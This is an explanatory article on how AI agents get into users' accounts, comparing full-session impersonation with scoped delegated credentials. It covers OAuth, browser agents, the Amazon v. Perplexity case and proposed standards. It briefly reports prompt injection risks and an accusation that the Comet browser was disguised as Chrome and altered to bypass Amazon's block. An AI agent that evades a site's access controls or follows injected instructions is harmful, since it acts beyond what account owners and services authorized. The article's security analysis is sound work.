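# Should AI agents use their users' full credentials or scoped, delegated authority?

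## How an AI agent gets into a person's accounts

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks in other software by opening pages, filling in forms and sending requests. Much of what people would like agents to do, such as shopping, booking travel or filing an expense claim, happens inside accounts. To get into an account, an agent needs a credential, which is anything that proves to a service who is asking, such as a password, cookie, key or token. The agent can work inside the user's own login, in which case the service receives the same kind of request that the user would have sent. Or it can use a credential of its own that identifies both the user and the agent and limits what the agent may do.

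Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a pair of running shoes from a particular shop for at most $120. The user has an account there with a saved card, a delivery address and several years of past orders. Anyone can search the catalogue, but only the account holder can check out with the saved card. How the agent gets that access determines what else it could do in the account, and whether anyone except the agent can enforce the $120 limit.

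### Passwords, sessions and tokens

A service separately checks who a user is (authentication) and what that user is allowed to do (authorization). A shop, for instance, authenticates a customer by password and then authorizes them to open only their own order history.

Nobody wants to type a password at every click, so websites keep sessions. When the user signs in, the shop's server checks the password once, makes a record of the login and sends the browser a session cookie, which is typically a long random string that points to the record. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request, and the server treats each of those requests as the user's. This logged-in state is the session. The password has dropped out of the process by now, and the cookie works for whoever, or whatever, controls the browser that holds it. (Some sites ask for the password again, or for a code from the user's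 phone, before a sensitive step. Between those checks the session is enough.)

Software that needs only part of an account can get limited access without the user's password, through a method much older than AI agents. For example, a scheduling app that needs to know when its user is busy sends the user to the calendar provider's own page. The user signs in there, and the provider shows that the app is requesting permission to read the calendar. If the user agrees, the provider issues the app an access token, a string that the app attaches to its requests. The token's scope lists the actions or data it permits. If the app tries to delete a meeting, the provider's server checks the scope and refuses. The user can cancel the app's access without changing the password. OAuth 2.0 is the web's common standard for issuing these tokens, and OpenID Connect extends it with a way to verify the user's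 identity.

How narrow the access is depends on what the app requests and what the user approves. The scheduling app in the example could only view the calendar. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for October announce a connection to Apple's iCloud calendar that lets ChatGPT change events as well as check the schedule.

An agent complicates the first of the two checks because the service now has two parties to authenticate. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, the service has to confirm the agent software's identity, authenticate the human, and record which permissions the human meant to give the agent. A session cookie identifies the human but doesn't identify the agent or record those permissions.

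### What an agent inherits

A browser agent operates websites by reading pages, clicking and typing. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical essay on such browsers, explains how the agent can use a person's login. An ordinary browser engine communicates with the site and displays the page. Software around the model, called the harness, sends the page's contents to the model, which usually runs on its provider's servers. The model returns an instruction, such as a click on the checkout button, and the engine carries it out, attaching the user's cookies. The model can work without seeing those cookies, as a human shopper does. An agent that shares none of the user's passwords, cookies or stored data has no more access to the user's accounts than a browser on a stranger's computer. When it shares all of them, in the essay's words, "it's basically the user".

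An AI agent that never sees the user's password can still have broad power over the account. Withholding the password does keep the model from leaking it through a chat log, and it keeps the agent from trying it on other sites. But the session that lets the agent buy a $110 pair of shoes also lets it buy a $400 pair and see the order history and perhaps the address book. The $120 limit exists only in the user's instruction to the agent, and the shop has no record of it.

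The number of accounts an agent can use depends on where it runs. In the user's everyday browser, it can use every account signed in at the time, which may well include webmail and a bank even if the task involves only a shoe shop. OpenAI offers this kind of access through a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the extension for tasks that need the user's existing profile, open tabs or signed-in session, and reminds users to check which account is active before letting ChatGPT continue.

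A remote browser runs on one of the AI company's computers and starts with no logins. The user signs in only where the task requires it, which for buying the shoes means one shop. A mistake or a prompt injection (text on a page that the agent takes for an instruction from its user) can therefore affect fewer accounts. Within the shop, though, the agent still has the same powers as in any ordinary logged-in session.

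An agent has the widest reach when it runs under the user's account on a computer, as many programming assistants do. Unless something confines it, it can open whatever the user can open, including any keys that other programs have left in configuration files. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, that local account access lets an agent both impersonate the user and act with broad powers, and that it is hard to show afterwards whether the user understood or agreed to a given action. NIST suggests running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine where they can execute code but access little else.

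### How current products handle the login

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's service for longer tasks, includes a remote browser called cloud browser. At first it could not sign in to websites; Notebookcheck dates the sign-in feature to 25 August 2026. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the shoe purchase would go roughly like this.

ChatGPT first asks whether it may visit the shop's site, as it does by default for any new site. The user can instead let ChatGPT review addresses itself and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. At the sign-in page, the agent stops, and a second model checks the request and the destination of the login details for signs of phishing. The agent then presents a form. The user enters the password and any security code, which go straight to the remote browser. The model does not see the username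 or password, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not store them. The agent then continues in the signed-in session. It asks for confirmation in the chat before it pays, even if the user has already allowed the site. If it gets stuck, the user can take over the browser.

After the purchase, the session stays available for future tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data. Notebookcheck points out that it is stored on a computer at OpenAI. A user who signed in once to buy shoes has therefore left the agent with a working login to the shop, possibly for weeks, depending on how long the shop's sessions last.

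Other OpenAI designs handle account access differently. In ChatGPT agent, according to OpenAI, the user takes control of a virtual browser to log in, and the system captures no screenshots during that time. Atlas, a separate browser, had a logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* says that the agent in this mode used no existing cookies and entered no account without the user's specific approval. It could have found the shoes and compared prices without that approval. OpenAI has since deprecated Atlas, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*, but a remote browser that starts with no saved logins preserves much of the logged-out design.

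Anthropic's Claude also has its own browser in a side panel of the desktop app. Anthropic says that Claude clicks, types and fills in forms there while the user watches, and that this browser does not rely on the user's normal one. Watching is an effective control only while the user keeps doing it. OpenAI's cloud browser can keep working after the user has closed the computer. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer, and users set in advance what they may do alone. Control over agents like these depends mostly on when they must stop and ask the user.

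OpenAI has built more controls around payment than around any other step. In November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet, at first for dots belonging to US Pro subscribers. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. The checkout receives a substitute payment credential, so neither the agent nor the shop gets the real card number. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) adds that every purchase requires a security check. For the shoes, this is a much stronger safeguard than a question in a chat window, because a person has to review the total and complete a scan. But it controls only the payment, so an agent that reached the checkout through the user's session can still read the old orders.

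Approvals of every kind also become less effective when agents ask for them too often. NIST compares such requests to an attack in which criminals flood someone with login prompts until the person taps "allow" to make them stop.

Nearly all of these controls sit on the agent's side. OpenAI's software determines when to ask the user for permission and which actions count as consequential, and the shop neither requires those questions nor sees the answers. Connected apps work differently, with ChatGPT reaching a service through a dedicated link instead of its web pages. The user can approve one action, allow low-risk actions in future, or in some cases allow everything the link supports. However, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* notes that a saved approval does not override the provider's own permissions, so the provider can still refuse a request that ChatGPT has misjudged. OpenAI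 tells users to prefer a connected app over the cloud browser when the app can do the job. Many shops offer no such link, which is a large part of why browser agents exist.

### Impersonation, delegation and three separate properties

An agent impersonates its user when it acts with the user's credentials and the service cannot distinguish between them, even if the user asked for this and no one intends harm. In delegation, the agent uses a credential that identifies both the agent and the user who granted it authority. South wants delegation to replace impersonation, and argues that agents which control a browser's visual interface bypass the authorization checks that services have built for software. For example, limiting the scope of a calendar token does not stop an agent from opening the calendar's web page in a signed-in browser and clicking "delete".

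Under delegation, the shoe shop would receive a credential showing that this user has authorized this agent to buy running shoes for up to $120. The shop's server would reject a $140 order, whatever the agent believed its instructions were, and the shop's log would record both the user and the agent. Under impersonation, the $140 order would go through and the log would record only the user.

That comparison makes the choice look like a single switch. In practice it bundles together three properties that can come apart:

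- whether the site can tell that an agent is acting;
- whether the agent has its own credential, tied to the user;
- whether the agent's powers are narrow.

OpenAI's cloud browser can prove its identity to a website, but this doesn't limit what it can do in a user's account. *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI's guide for website operators, explains that the browser puts a cryptographic signature on its requests, which a site can check against a public key to confirm that they come from ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote the guide shortly before the browser could sign in to anything. Now that it can, a shop may receive a request with both a valid ChatGPT signature and a customer's session cookie. The signature identifies OpenAI's browser and the cookie identifies the customer, but neither records what the customer agreed to, and the session still gives the same access as before. The shop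 could use the signature to treat agents differently, for example by letting ChatGPT browse but not check out. However, the shop would choose any such limit, and it wouldn't reflect the $120 the user agreed to.

API keys are long strings that programs use to call a service directly. A user can create a key for an agent, separate from their password, and cancel it later. But NIST describes such keys as giving broad, unscoped access, and a key does not prove who is presenting it, since anyone who copies it can use it.

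An agent's access can also be limited when the service can't tell that an agent is involved. For example, an employee whose purchasing account at the shop is capped at $120 per order might let an agent use that login. The shop would enforce the cap without ever learning that software placed the order.

| Arrangement | Can the site tell that an agent is acting? | Own credential tied to the user? | Narrow powers? |
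|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's signed-in browser | Not from the login | No | No |
| Signed-in cloud browser with signed requests | Yes, if the site checks the signature | No; the signature identifies only ChatGPT | No |
| API key made for the agent | Only if the service knows what the key is for | Partly; anyone with a copy can use it | Usually not |
| Agent using a capped purchasing account | Not from the login | No | Yes |
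| Delegated credential for shoes up to $120 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who disagree about agent access are often arguing about different columns of this table. In its lawsuit against Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, Amazon demands that agents identify themselves when they enter customers' accounts, which concerns the first column. An agent could do that and still have full access to the account. The third column matters to someone worried about a $400 shoe order, and the second to someone who has to work out afterwards who authorized it.

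## The case for letting an agent use its user's own login

Perplexity has made the boldest argument for letting an agent work inside its user's login. The AI assistant in its Comet browser can search a shop, compare products and check out through whatever account the user is signed in to. Amazon demanded that the assistant identify itself or stay out of its store, and a few days later, on 4 November 2025, Perplexity replied with a post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation".

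### An assistant with its user's permissions

*Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* reports Perplexity's argument that an assistant acting at a person's direction automatically has the "same permissions" as that person. Perplexity concludes that a site should not be able to tell the two apart. Companies, it wrote, "have no right to discriminate against users based on which AI they've chosen" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). On this view, a shop has no more say over a customer's assistant than over the customer's choice of browser.

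Shops have used algorithms for years to decide what customers see, and Perplexity also says in the post that an agent working only for the user could give customers back some of that control. If the agent has to identify itself, the shop can steer it or turn it away.

A more practical argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's rights, is that a login works on sites that offer agents no other way in. Delegation requires the site to issue or accept a new kind of credential. Small shops, dentists and parking offices already have sign-in pages, but they could take a very long time to support delegation, if they ever do, and some sites have commercial reasons never to do so.

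Perplexity's argument covers what the shop may forbid, but not who makes sure the agent keeps to the user's own limits, such as the $120 budget for the shoes.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon says that applications that buy from other businesses for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares them to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines.

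The comparison fits Perplexity's earlier "Buy with Pro" feature better than it fits Comet. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), the letter that Amazon's lawyer sent on 31 October, says that in 2024 the feature placed customers' orders through a handful of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. That is close to what a delivery app does. With Comet, customers use their own accounts on their own computers, so Perplexity can more plausibly say that it only supplies a tool.

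Amazon's complaint about disguise is harder to dismiss. Every browser sends sites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the browser. Kaba accuses Perplexity of presenting Comet as Google Chrome and of changing the software to get past a block Amazon had put up. A customer's right to choose an assistant doesn't obviously give the assistant's maker a right to bypass the shop's defences.

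In the letter, Kaba also complains that Comet may not pick the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Kaba raises security concerns too, citing published reports that attackers could hijack the assistant or lead it into phishing sites, and pointing out that Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details.

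Perplexity replied that Comet stores credentials only on the user's device. This answers the worry about collected passwords, but an attacker who hijacks the assistant doesn't need a password, because the session is already open. A browser that protects passwords may also fail to protect other data. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports a suit over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works.

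Perplexity answered the complaint about shopping quality by saying that Amazon cares more about showing people ads, sponsored results and "confusing offers" than about making shopping easier. Amazon certainly has that incentive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, pointed to a 2016 ProPublica investigation which found that Amazon's ranking of products by price hid the best deals from many customers. None of this makes the security complaint false, because a company can have a real security problem with a competitor's product and also welcome a reason to keep it out.

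### From the first warnings to the injunction

Amazon and Perplexity had been arguing for about a year before they reached court. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop "Buy with Pro" and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms. In early August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent in customers' accounts and complained. According to the complaint, as PPC Land reports it, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. The letter of 31 October set a deadline of 3 November, and Amazon sued the next day.

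Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA covers anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Violators can face criminal penalties, and a company that sues must also show at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

The most important precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's updates from several social networks, and its users let it into their Facebook accounts. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked it, but it carried on. The court held that Facebook could revoke the company's permission even though the users still consented, and that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing after that.

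Judge Maxine Chesney applied the same reasoning to Comet on 9 March 2026. She found "strong evidence" of unauthorized access, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, and barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems. She also ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The order never took effect because she delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit put it on hold as that week ended, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

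### What the civil-liberties groups argued

Several civil-liberties and internet groups filed briefs supporting Perplexity in April, but their argument was narrower than the one in its post. They argued that Amazon could not use an anti-hacking law, the CFAA, against a tool like Comet, not that Amazon must admit every agent or that agents should be indistinguishable from people. Mozilla's *Anti-hacking laws should not be used to lock up the open internet* grants that agents raise many difficult legal and policy questions, but objects to stretching the CFAA to answer them.

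EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which Mozilla joined, makes two main legal arguments. The first is that Perplexity never accesses Amazon's computers, because only the browser on the user's machine communicates with them. The second is that most Amazon pages are open to anyone, and the Ninth Circuit had already held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that the ban on access "without authorization" doesn't apply to public pages. The second argument helps an agent that compares shoe prices, but it doesn't help much with checkout or order history, which require a login.

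EFF's policy argument is about who gets to approve software. Facebook threatened the makers of a small alternative browser under anti-hacking laws in 2020, and EFF warns that the same theory would let sites forbid password managers and screen readers. It also cites an estimate that airlines' success in undermining fare-comparison services costs US consumers $7.3 billion a year. (This sits awkwardly with Amazon's choice of airlines and travel agencies as its model of good practice.)

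The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote mainly about journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study how large platforms treat people. They argue that if a platform can make this work a crime just by sending a letter, platforms will send letters to their critics. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) comes closest to Perplexity's position when it argues that a service acting with a user's consent "stands in the user's shoes", though the ACLU is only interpreting the word "authorization" in one statute.

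### Why the route of the data decided the appeal

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction, and its reasons depended heavily on how Comet is built. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon's servers.

The judges concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, which means a person or a company, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Power Ventures* was different because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the earlier court had focused on authorization and largely assumed access. The judges also worried that Comet's users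 might face criminal charges under Amazon's theory just for using an AI browser.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the court thought the complaints about prices and product choice were abstract and the cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. That judgment was about the evidence in this case and doesn't establish that browser agents are safe.

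The ruling therefore gives Perplexity less than its post asked for. It is preliminary and concerns two anti-hacking statutes, and the court expressly declined to create a general legal regime for AI agents. Tort and contract claims remain open, and a footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service with users. Such terms can matter even when an anti-hacking claim fails. hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, won on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit. It then lost on breach of LinkedIn's user agreement and became subject to a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages, according to Ropes & Gray.

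Cooley warns that an agent carries more legal risk if it does not use the user's computer as a relay. A remote browser like OpenAI's contacts the shop from the AI company's own machines, so on the court's reasoning its maker may be easier to sue, even though this design puts fewer of the user's accounts at risk.

The ruling also leaves users exposed, because if the user is the one accessing Amazon, then perhaps Amazon's complaint is against the user. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). He thinks it would be bad if people had to check whether they were allowed to visit each site. But he also asks why the law shouldn't back a server owner's clear refusal, and he expects no easy answer.

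### What Amazon did next

Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that site owners are entitled to guard against "rogue actions" by agents and are best placed to do so (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case continued in the lower court.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers showed, and that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation could matter a good deal if it concerns how Comet communicates, because the August ruling was explicitly limited to the facts before the court.

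The same weekend, Amazon blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords, which go into secure storage. Amazon used a popup to tell customers who sent Muse to its store that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon could therefore refuse an agent without the CFAA, as long as it could recognize the agent.

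### If a site can identify an agent, it can exclude it

A user-agent string is poor evidence of identity, because a program can put any text in it. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, supports a stronger method called Web Bot Auth, in which agents sign their requests. OpenAI's cloud browser does this. The agent's operator publishes its public key at a known address on its domain. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, can look up the key there and check the signature. The signature covers the site's name and an expiry time, so someone who copies it can't use it on another site or after it expires.

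Cloudflare calls agents that pass this check "signed agents" and lets its customers set rules for them. The signature identifies the agent's operator but not its user.

One objection to making agents identify themselves is that whoever can identify an agent can also block it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was partly about Perplexity's refusal to send an identifying user-agent string, and SCC Online (2026) reports Amazon's statement that such a string would let it block the assistant. From Perplexity's perspective, Amazon was asking for transparency in order to shut it out. The same worry applies to Cloudflare, which recognizes agents for a large part of the web and so has some power over which ones get in.

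An agent can't depend on disguise for access either, because the disguise can fail whenever the site improves its detection. Amazon detected both Comet and Muse without their cooperation. Disguise also hurts honest agents, because a site that can't tell a customer's assistant from a thief's script has a good reason to block both.

The objection would be weaker if a site admitted agents because they identify themselves. Amazon may soon provide evidence that supports the objection instead. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. If that includes OpenAI's cloud browser, Amazon will be blocking an agent even though it signs its requests.

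### What happened when banks faced the same question

Banks and the makers of budgeting apps have already had much of this argument. Mint, a popular American budgeting app launched in 2007, asked people for their online banking usernames and passwords. The app or its data supplier signed in as the customer and copied balances and transactions off the pages, a practice known as screen scraping. This worked even with banks that had not agreed to it. But the apps or their suppliers had to store passwords that might also allow payments, and a customer who wanted to cut off one app had to change the password, which cut off all the others too.

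Banks complained about security and the load on their servers, and in 2015 some large US banks cut off or slowed the scrapers' access. Over the following years many banks agreed to use tokens, which let an app read only the accounts the customer had picked. Tokens improved security, but they also gave the banks control over access, and a company that had given up passwords could not easily go back to them. In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase told data companies it would start charging for access, and Plaid, one of the largest, agreed to pay that September.

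US law was supposed to settle whether banks could do this. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, and in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to carry it out. The rule would have required banks to share data, without charging a fee, with apps that the customer had authorized. Banks sued at once. Under new leadership, the bureau reopened the rule in 2025, including the question of fees. In October that year a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering, which left price and access to be set by private contracts.

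In the European Union, by contrast, the second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, requires banks to give licensed providers access to a payment account when the customer consents. A bank can't insist on a contract first, but the providers must identify themselves to it. If the bank's dedicated channel fails, they can generally use the customer's ordinary online banking pages instead, though they must still identify themselves. A bank may refuse a provider only for justified reasons related to fraud or unauthorized access, and must report the refusal to its regulator. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on replacement rules that keep the basic duty to give access.

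Perplexity's supporters can fairly argue from this history that companies that logged in as the customer built a useful service years before the banks offered anything better, and that once the banks controlled the replacement, at least one of them used it to charge for access. Amazon's supporters can point out that tokens fixed problems that password sharing could not, and that Europe opened up banking without ever allowing anonymous access.

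The precedent has limits for both sides. Section 1033 and the European directive protect people's access to their own financial data and, in Europe, their payments. Neither gives a shopper the right to send an agent into a store, and it is easier to buy shoes somewhere else than to move a bank account. Europe does show that a service can identify itself without being shut out when a regulator limits the grounds for refusal. Shopping agents have no such regulator, so a company that agrees to sign its agent's requests relies on the shop's goodwill unless the shop promises access in return.

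## The case for giving an agent limited authority that others can check

A signed request can show a shop which company runs an agent, but not what the customer agreed to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that covers both. A service that receives it should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a particular person, and that this person has permitted what the agent is trying to do.

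They object that in current practice, limits such as the $120 budget never reach the service, so it can't help enforce them. South and colleagues also imagine a medical agent that can read text but not video. It logs in to a patient portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it access to everything the doctor could see, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent writes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its routine caveat. If the credential had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

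### How the three tokens fit together

The proposal extends OpenID Connect, in which a company such as Google (the OpenID provider) vouches for a user's identity to other sites. The user signs in to the provider and registers the agent there, or the AI company handles the registration in the background when the user creates an assistant. The agent then carries three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person. The provider issues and signs it, as it does when someone uses a Google account to sign in to a website.
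- The agent-ID token identifies the agent, and can also describe its abilities, known weaknesses and links to other AI systems. South and colleagues are less definite about who issues this one. The agent's owner controls its keys, and a service can look the agent up with the provider.
- The delegation token records that this user has authorized this agent, on what terms and until when. The user issues and signs it.

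The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short string computed from data, and any change to the data changes the hash. Someone who steals the delegation token can't pair it with a different agent's ID token, because the hash won't match. Before granting access, the service checks the signatures, the references and the expiry time, and can also check whether the user has withdrawn permission. The delegation token may include an address where the service can log what the agent did.

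South and colleagues suggest that AI companies could act as OpenID providers, with no change for the user. But the company that made the agent would then also vouch for it.

### Turning an instruction into a rule

Permissions can limit an agent to certain tasks, such as "buy running shoes", or to certain resources, such as the shop's ordering service but not the order history. South and colleagues recommend starting with resources, because ordinary software can enforce a list of folders, databases or web addresses without interpreting anything. Deciding whether a click is part of "buying running shoes" takes judgment, and a model can judge wrongly or be tricked.

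Few people would write such a list by hand, so the paper proposes that a model draft it. In its example, a user wants an agent to work in the folders about "projectAlpha" but stay out of the financial ones. The model writes a machine-readable rule that allows the project's folders and denies one called "financials2023". The user corrects the rule if necessary and approves it. Ordinary access-control software then enforces it, regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions.

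South and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. The user may miss a small error, especially in a long policy. An attacker may use prompt injection against the model that drafts the rule to gain permissions the user never meant to give. Rules also go out of date. If a colleague adds a folder of financial forecasts to the project next month, a rule that excludes only "financials2023" might leave the new folder open to the agent.

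The paper's main text reports no trial of the system and leaves to future work how reliably a model can translate instructions into rules. The design is careful, but it is still uncertain whether ordinary users could review these rules well.

### The shoe purchase with a token and a mandate

The token below is a made-up example. Its field names follow OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, not the three-token design. Under Token Exchange, the agent's software can present proof of the user's identity and its own, and receive a single token that names both.

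```
{
  "iss":   "shoe-shop-login",
  "sub":   "customer-4821",
  "act":   { "sub": "shopping-agent-17" },
  "aud":   "shoe-shop-orders",
  "scope": "catalogue:read orders:create",
  "exp":   1796493600
}
```

The shop's login server issued this token ("iss"). The customer is the subject ("sub") and the agent is the actor ("act"). The token works only at the shop's ordering service ("aud", for audience), where it lets the agent search the catalogue and place orders. It expires at 18:00 UTC on 5 December 2026, a time written as seconds since 1970.

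When the agent orders a $110 pair, the ordering service checks the login server's signature on the token and the token's audience, expiry time and scope, then logs the order under both names. If the agent requests the customer's old orders, the service refuses because the scope doesn't include them. Someone who copied the token could still use it until it expired, unless the shop tied it to a cryptographic key that only the agent holds. NIST recommends a method for this called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession.

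This token would also let the agent buy the $400 pair, because the scope "orders:create" is only a label and can't specify an amount. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add structured details such as a price limit to the request and the token, but the shop has to write the code that enforces them.

A payment mandate puts the limit in a separate record that the payment companies can check too. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a mandate is a digitally signed statement of what the user authorized. For the shoes, it might look like this (again, the example is illustrative and simplified):

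| Part of the mandate | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | One pair of running shoes, size 42 |
| Price limit | $120, including delivery |
| Valid until | 18:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 |
| Signature | Made with a key on the user's own device |

If the user is present at checkout, the shop puts together a cart with the exact item and price, and the user signs off on it. If the user is away, the agent relies on a mandate like the one above, which the user signed beforehand. The card network and the bank also receive a separate record showing that an agent took part.

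An order for $140 wouldn't match the mandate, so the shop or a payment company could refuse it. If the customer later disputed the charge, everyone involved could check the same signed record. The mandate can't ensure that the agent chooses well, since a $119 pair that the customer finds ugly would still satisfy it. The token, not the mandate, controls what the agent can read in the account.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests so that merchants can recognize agents Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a particular agent a substitute card credential to pay with.

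### How far the standards have got

The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper, edited by South, finds that OAuth already works well when a single organization controls access and the user is present, as when an employee's agent uses the company's own tools. OAuth may fall short when an agent moves between organizations or keeps working after the user has left, and always-on shopping agents do both. The paper does not discuss browser agents in detail, so its practical advice mostly concerns agents that connect to services through dedicated links.

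More detailed work is under way at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft there, and each version expires after six months, so a draft's existence is weak evidence that it has support.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, argue that existing standards can meet most of the need. In their scheme, the user signs in and approves the request with an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The agent then proves its own identity to that server and receives a token, without needing the user's credentials. The draft forbids giving the language model any credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. It also requires the authorization server to confirm the request, perhaps by sending a notification to the user's phone, because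 a click in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization. Under that rule, ChatGPT's request for confirmation in the chat before it pays would not be enough by itself.

The drafts disagree about where a token should name the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identifier in the "client_id" field, which normally identifies an app registered with the authorization server. McGuinness (2026) objects in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that one registered app may run many agents. If an AI company registered its assistant once for all its customers, "client_id" would identify the product but not the agent that placed a particular order. McGuinness prefers the "act" field, which can also hold a chain of actors. In the draft's example, Alice has an agent book a business trip, and the request passes from her employer's systems to a booking company and then to one of that company's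 internal tools. At each stage, the tokens name Alice as the subject, while "act" shows who is making the request.

Other drafts deal with the steps before the agent gets its token. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposes naming the agent in the authorization request, so that the user explicitly consents to that agent. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes Cross-App Access, which lets an app get a token for another company's service through an identity provider that the service already trusts for sign-on, so the user doesn't have to log in again. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) covers consent, limited tokens and how to pass on narrower permissions, using existing parts wherever possible.

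| Draft | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by the IETF's working group on software identity, which replaced it with a draft of its own |
| McGuinness | Individual draft; the April version ran until 1 November |
| Senarath, later with Dissanayaka | Individual draft; expired in February |
| Parecki and colleagues | Working-group draft; the May version ran until 22 November |
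| Kumar | Individual draft; valid until 3 March 2027 |

A more general draft covers how to carry identity and authorization between organizations. It is further along, and the IETF opened its last call, a final round of public review, on 27 April 2026.

In February 2026, NIST began its own project by publishing a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026) replied that users and agents expect fine-grained control from identity systems that are "still maturing".

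By August NIST opposed letting agents use people's own logins. "Credential sharing is a bad idea in all contexts," it wrote in a post, whether people share with each other or with software. It wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to whoever operates it. NIST published a second post, on design tenets for agent identity systems, on 27 October. Both posts are advice that no shop or AI company has to follow.

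### The Model Context Protocol learns to check tokens

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, has become the leading way to connect language models to outside tools. A service offers its tools through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to that server as a client. MCP's original design had no authentication.

A March 2025 revision of MCP added authorization rules based on OAuth 2.1, an update to OAuth 2.0. Identity specialists soon objected that the rules treated the MCP server as an authorization server too. A developer who only wanted to offer an agent a calendar tool could end up also building a login and token system, which is easy to get wrong. Aaron Parecki of Okta, an identity company, argued that the MCP server should only check tokens, and that a system built for the purpose should issue them.

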